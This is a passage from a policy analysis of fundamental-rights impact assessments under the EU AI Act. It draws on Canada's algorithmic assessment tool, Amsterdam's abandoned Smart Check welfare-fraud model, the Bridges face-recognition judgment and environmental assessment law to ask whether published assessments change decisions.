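Suppose a nurse who trained abroad complains to an equality body that the hospital never invites people like her to interview. The body could request and compare the hospital's FRIA and the software company's documentation. If the company had warned in its manual that the tool was trained on few foreign diplomas, and the hospital had not mentioned this in its FRIA, the body would have good evidence that the hospital had overlooked a known risk. If the body could not explain the low scores from the documents,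 it could ask for a test with paired CVs.

This power matters most where the public has the least information. ECNL points out that banks and insurers do not have to publish even a summary of their FRIAs, and that the EU database keeps information about police, migration and border systems in a closed section. For many of those systems, data protection authorities will act as market surveillance authorities. They have long experience of investigating organisations, but they will need to look beyond data protection to notice what FRA's interviewees missed.

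Several of these bodies may struggle to do the work. FRA reported in 2024 that some data protection authorities already lacked the resources for their duties, partly because EU laws such as the AI Act kept adding to those duties. It expects demand for expert advice and supervision to grow because few providers and deployers know which rights their systems affect. An equality body may have lawyers who can recognise indirect discrimination but nobody who can tell whether a company's bias test used the right data.

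Article 77 also works mainly case by case. A small equality body could learn more about the general quality of FRIAs by reading a random sample than by waiting for complaints, and the sample would take fewer resources than investigating every system. But the body may request documents only when it needs them for its work, and an authority reluctant to share them could argue that a random sample does not meet that condition.

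## Do published impact assessments change decisions?

Published impact assessments have sometimes led organisations to redesign an AI system, but there is little evidence that they stop one. The best-documented case of an organisation abandoning a system it had assessed is Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. The city stopped the project after a live trial, more than a year after its own advisory council had called for it to end. Environmental assessments, which have a much longer record, have also changed the details of projects far more often than they have prevented them.

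### How an assessment could matter

An assessment can change a decision through learning, outside pressure or the law. Learning, which doesn't require publication, happens when the people who write the assessment discover something and redesign the system. For example, a recruiter at a meeting about the hospital's FRIA might mention that nobody reads past the thirtieth name, and the head of recruitment might change the process the next day.

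Outside pressure usually depends on publication. A nurses' association could read that the hospital had found low scores for foreign diplomas and ask what it had done about them. The prospect of such a question may be enough to make staff correct the fault first.

The law matters when a court or regulator uses the assessment, for example by treating the omission of a known risk as evidence of neglect. For this, the court or regulator needs access to the document, even if the public never sees it.

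An impact assessment can fail to change a decision for several reasons. If staff do the assessment after signing the contract, they learn about problems too late. Outsiders can't object to a problem that the published version leaves out, and a court can act only if someone who was harmed knows enough to sue.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Organisations that take assessments seriously are probably more careful in other ways too. Suppose 100 public bodies use similar AI systems. The 40 careful ones publish an assessment, and 4 of them later lose a discrimination case. The 60 careless ones publish nothing, and 18 of them lose one. The rates are 10% and 30%, but the assessments may not have caused any of the difference.

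Projects that end early create the opposite error. If ten hospitals assessed the same ranking tool and three decided not to use it, the public record might contain only the other seven assessments. A researcher who read those seven could wrongly conclude that assessments never stop a project.

A final document can also leave out what its writers learned while preparing it. If the hospital fixed its application form in May and published its assessment in June, readers would learn that the form works with screen readers, but not that it had failed to in April.

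A government could get better evidence by phasing in the publication of impact assessments. It could choose at random which public bodies start in the first year, then compare their complaints, error rates and abandoned projects with those of bodies that have not yet started. No government appears to have tried this with AI, so the evidence consists mainly of individual cases.

### What EU law makes public

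Under Article 49(3) of the AI Act, public authorities, EU institutions and anyone acting on their behalf must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database before they start. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, Annex VIII requires them to enter contact details, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the findings of the fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) and, where one was necessary, a summary of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). They must also keep the entry up to date.

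Many deployers are exempt from some or all of this.

| Deployer and use | Where the deployer registers | FRIA summary in the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Public hospital that ranks job applicants | Public section | Yes |
| Bank that scores borrowers, or insurer that prices life or health cover | Nowhere | No |
| Private clinic that provides a public service | Nowhere, unless it acts on behalf of a public authority | Only if it has to register |
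| Police, migration, asylum or border authority | Restricted section | No |

Only the Commission and certain national authorities can access the restricted section. It will contain no FRIA or DPIA summaries, because Article 49(4) limits these entries to the contact details and the link. The market surveillance authority should still have the FRIA's results from the deployer's notification, but the public gets no summary for some of the uses that can harm people most.

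It is unclear whether a private clinic under a public contract acts "on behalf of" the authority that pays it. If it does not, the clinic and a public hospital in the same town could use the same tool on similar applicants, and only the hospital would have to publish anything.

The Act sets no minimum content for the summary. The public hospital might write that it had found a medium risk of discrimination and taken appropriate measures. A nurse reading this would not learn which applicants were at risk, or that the measure was to have a recruiter read certain CVs. She could ask for the full assessment under her country's freedom of information law, but these laws differ and often exempt commercial secrets.

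Registration also comes after the purchase, possibly by months, and the Act provides no public comment period. A project that the hospital abandoned before first use would never enter the EU database, so the database will have the same gap as the records from the seven hospitals above.

### Canada's compulsory assessments

Canada requires more of its federal departments, which must publish their full assessment results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire for systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Departments must complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the later version.

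The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
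| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

Higher levels bring stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement in the decision, so a small difference in the answers can change which requirements apply. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, a deduction lowers the score to 45%, which is Level II, but with 61 points there is no deduction and the system stays at Level III.

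Adding up the points creates a bigger problem, because a total can dilute serious harm, as averages do in FRIAs. Questions about the system's impact, which cover rights, health, dignity and economic interests, are worth at most 52 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no points elsewhere would score only 31%, and the tool would rate its impact as moderate. In practice, a system with such severe effects would nearly always gain points for its data or design as well.

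Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is a sensible penalty on questions about mitigation, but on questions about risk it gives a department that has never investigated a possible harm a better score than one that looked and found it.

Canadian departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported only one submission early on, from the Treasury Board itself. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024, five years after the rules took effect. Departments have added others since, and Canada's Open Government Portal includes one from August 2025 on face recognition for passports. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting a US risk framework to Canadian rules, existing systems had until 24 June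 2026 to comply. The number may therefore have grown considerably this year.

Outsiders can count the published assessments but cannot tell how many are missing, as with New York's hiring audits. Western News (2024) reported that researchers had found 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies. The government's register, published in November 2025, lists more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). But the register includes early research and tools that make no decisions about anyone, and these need no assessment.

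Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. These systems may still need an assessment, because an official can use an internal tool to decide a visa application. The entries described technical capabilities and efficiency, but usually left out how much discretion staff had, what training they received and how uncertain the results were. Das and colleagues warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They studied only the register's descriptions, not the systems themselves or the longer impact assessments, which include questions about some of the omitted details.

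None of this research identifies a Canadian system that a department redesigned or dropped because of its assessment. Departments already complete the questionnaire twice. Requiring them to publish both versions could make such cases visible, because readers could see which answers changed between design and launch.

The timing of publication has improved in Canada, at least on paper. In a government review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed it among the policy's weaknesses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* now requires departments to release the final results of an assessment before the system goes into production. Outsiders can then object before the system affects anyone, although by then the department has already built or bought it.

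### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project. Before Smart Check, caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applications, a greater proportion of them incorrect, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

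The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and staff could see how each fact affected the score. The developers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnic origin.

Few public bodies have assessed a system as thoroughly as the city assessed *Researchworthiness*. The system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists a DPIA, an AI impact assessment, a security check and a human rights assessment using the FRAIA method. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

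The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to the use of age. The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, but continued with the project.

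In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Experts checked the people it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
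| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On three of these measures the model treated foreign nationals worse, and on the last it treated Dutch nationals worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

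The city had also measured its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved it. In a new test, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but men still fared worse than women. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, which the city did not notice because it had not checked its results for parents.

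The register entry appeared in spring 2023 and described the model as fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the trial on real applicants.

### The trial and the decision to stop

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the trial, which ended that summer. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

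The extra investigations probably happened because the city had set the score for flagging someone too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the score. Nobody has found an equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may have played a part. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 1.22 times as often as men, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from roughly 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, meaning no difference. A trial of this size could therefore easily fail to settle whether the model discriminated.

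A more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight on performance because Lighthouse Reports published figures for each group along with its code. However, those figures came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not show that the model did not discriminate.

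In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Which step ended the project?

Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check seems to have been decisive. Before it, the city had a human rights assessment, several approvals and a bias test that the corrected model had passed, all of which supported going ahead. If the city had relied on these alone, it would probably have put Smart Check into regular use.

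But the trial's results alone don't explain the decision, since the project team saw the same figures and wanted to continue. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of the project, and Groot Wassink, an elected politician, had to defend the outcome in public. He later said that an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

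After earlier scandals, a mistake would do more political damage. In the national childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports were also watching this project, and had requested Smart Check's files in January 2023, before the trial began.

Consultation had a smaller but visible effect. The Participation Council's objections led to changes in the variables, but its advice to stop had no effect for twenty months. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, also recommended ending the project, a few weeks before Groot Wassink ended it. His advice may have helped, but it came after the trial, so its influence can't be separated from that of the trial's results.

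The human rights assessment is the hardest step to judge because neither account of the project describes what it changed. It may have persuaded the city to test for bias and to set the condition on discrimination. But the city had seen other Dutch algorithms fail and may have planned to do both anyway.

Stopping the model also did not end the discrimination. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on bias in their work but has postponed it several times. A FRIA of the model alone would not have compared it with the caseworkers, and that comparison helps show whether stopping the model was better for applicants.

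### The Bridges judgment

In 2020, a court counted a faulty impact assessment against a police force. South Wales Police had been testing live face recognition since 2017, using cameras that compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras once while shopping in Cardiff and once at a protest. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019 and considered the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) adequate.

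The Court of Appeal of England and Wales disagreed in August 2020, ruling that the law and the force's policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras, so the interference with Bridges's right to private life had no proper legal basis. Because the DPIA was written on the assumption that there was no such breach, the court held that it failed to assess the risks to people's rights properly, or to set out measures against them, as the Data Protection Act 2018 required.

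The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted this as understandable, but held that a public authority still had its own duty to check. The same reasoning would count against a hospital that copied its software supplier's assurances into a FRIA.

The judgment shows that completing an assessment is not enough if its legal analysis is wrong. But Bridges would have won without the DPIA ground, because he also won on two others, and the DPIA's failure followed from the court's finding on private life. The court declared the force's use of live face recognition unlawful but did not ban the technology. The force later returned to it but changed how it used the system, with new policies and after the National Physical Laboratory had tested a newer version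 of the software.

Bridges also knew about the technology and had a campaign group to support him, advantages that few rejected job applicants would have. No court has yet ruled on a deficient FRIA under the AI Act, and judges could treat it differently from a deficient DPIA.

### The environmental record

Under the US environmental law of 1970, an agency planning a major project, such as a dam or a motorway, must publish a draft impact statement comparing alternatives, invite comments and respond to them. In 1971 a federal appeals court made clear in the Calvert Cliffs case, about a nuclear power station, that judges would enforce these steps strictly. Courts can delay a project until the agency has done its analysis properly, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that an agency that has properly considered the harm may still go ahead.

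Researchers disagree about how often environmental assessments change decisions, partly because they measure it differently. Some ask officials whether an assessment mattered, while others compare plans before and after it. The overall pattern is clearer, with a 2004 research review by Matthew Cashmore and colleagues concluding that the assessments had a limited influence on design and approval, mostly through modest adjustments. A developer might move a road away from a wetland, add a noise barrier or avoid building in the nesting season. Assessments rarely led to outright refusals.

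*Making Bureaucracies Think*, Serge Taylor's 1984 study of the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, helps explain when the process works. Both agencies had to employ analysts to write environmental impact statements. These analysts could improve projects from within, but they had more influence when outsiders could threaten a lawsuit or a public fight. An engineer who might ignore a colleague's concern about fish would listen if it could delay the dam by two years.

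Assessments also have more influence when they are done early. An assessment can affect the choice of route while engineers are still comparing options, but once they have bought the land, it can lead to little more than noise barriers. The Dutch organisations that assessed algorithms they had already built had a similar experience.

These conditions suggest that a FRIA should start before the purchase, compare the tool with other ways of hiring, and give someone outside the project the power to delay it, although Article 27 does not require any of these steps.

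The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. Unlike the hospital's future applicants, people who live beside a planned motorway know that it will affect them, and they can organise before construction starts. Many large projects also need a permit, so an authority reads the environmental statement before deciding, whereas Article 27 only requires a deployer to send a notification.

A city can try out an AI model on 1,600 people and then withdraw it, as Amsterdam did. A dam or motorway is nearly permanent, so predictions about its effects have to be good before it is built. With AI, a modest assessment followed by a careful trial and a willingness to stop may protect people better than a long prediction. However, an AI assessment also goes out of date sooner, because a company can change the software every month.

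### Does publication make assessments defensive?

Some officials and companies fear that a published assessment will be too guarded to be useful. If the hospital's lawyers know that a rejected applicant may read it, they may remove every frank sentence. The head of recruitment is also unlikely to write "our recruiters ignore most of the list" if a newspaper might quote it.

US environmental impact statements offer some support for this view. A White House review found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Part of that length reflects complicated projects, but agencies also had a reason to include anything a judge might later fault them for omitting. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices.

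Published AI records can be selective too. The Dutch register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still lists equal treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages but does not mention the trial results, so someone who read only the entry would think Amsterdam had stopped using a model that worked.

The organisations that FRA interviewed mostly worked without public scrutiny, and none of them assessed rights in a structured way. Defenders of secrecy assume that people write more candidly when nobody outside will read the result, but secrecy evidently doesn't make an assessment thorough by itself. It also removes one of the few consequences of doing the work badly, especially if the market surveillance authority never opens the file.

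In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, published by CECU, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) argue that publishing assessments also lets organisations learn from one another. If ten hospitals use the same ranking tool, one may discover a problem with how it treats foreign diplomas, and the other nine could read about it. They also describe RisCanvi, a system that has rated the risk of reoffending in Catalan prisons since 2009. The authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessments or their consequences, and much of what the public knows came from journalists. Outside researchers later found that the system tended to rate risks too high. Earlier publication might have brought that criticism sooner, although it would not have guaranteed a correction.

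Amsterdam provides the best argument for openness, because outsiders found a problem the city had missed. Lighthouse Reports could show that parents were at a disadvantage because it had the model and the group results. The summary that Annex VIII requires would not have been enough. But Amsterdam's openness also led to an international story about its failure, while Lighthouse Reports had to fight for more than a year to get similar files from other authorities. Other cities might therefore decide to disclose as little as the law allows.

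Publication seems more useful for facts that outsiders can check than for general descriptions of risk. For example, a hospital that uses an AI tool to select nurses could publish selection and error rates for each group, what it changed after the first assessment, and the name of the person who approved the tool. It could keep interview notes and security weaknesses confidential, as long as the regulator received them. A table showing that the tool missed 20% of qualified local nurses and 35% of those trained abroad would be harder for lawyers to soften than a paragraph about fairness.

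Organisations should also publish a short record of the projects they stop. If the hospital rejected the ranking tool because of those figures, it would have no use of the tool to register, and the next hospital to consider it might never learn about the figures.
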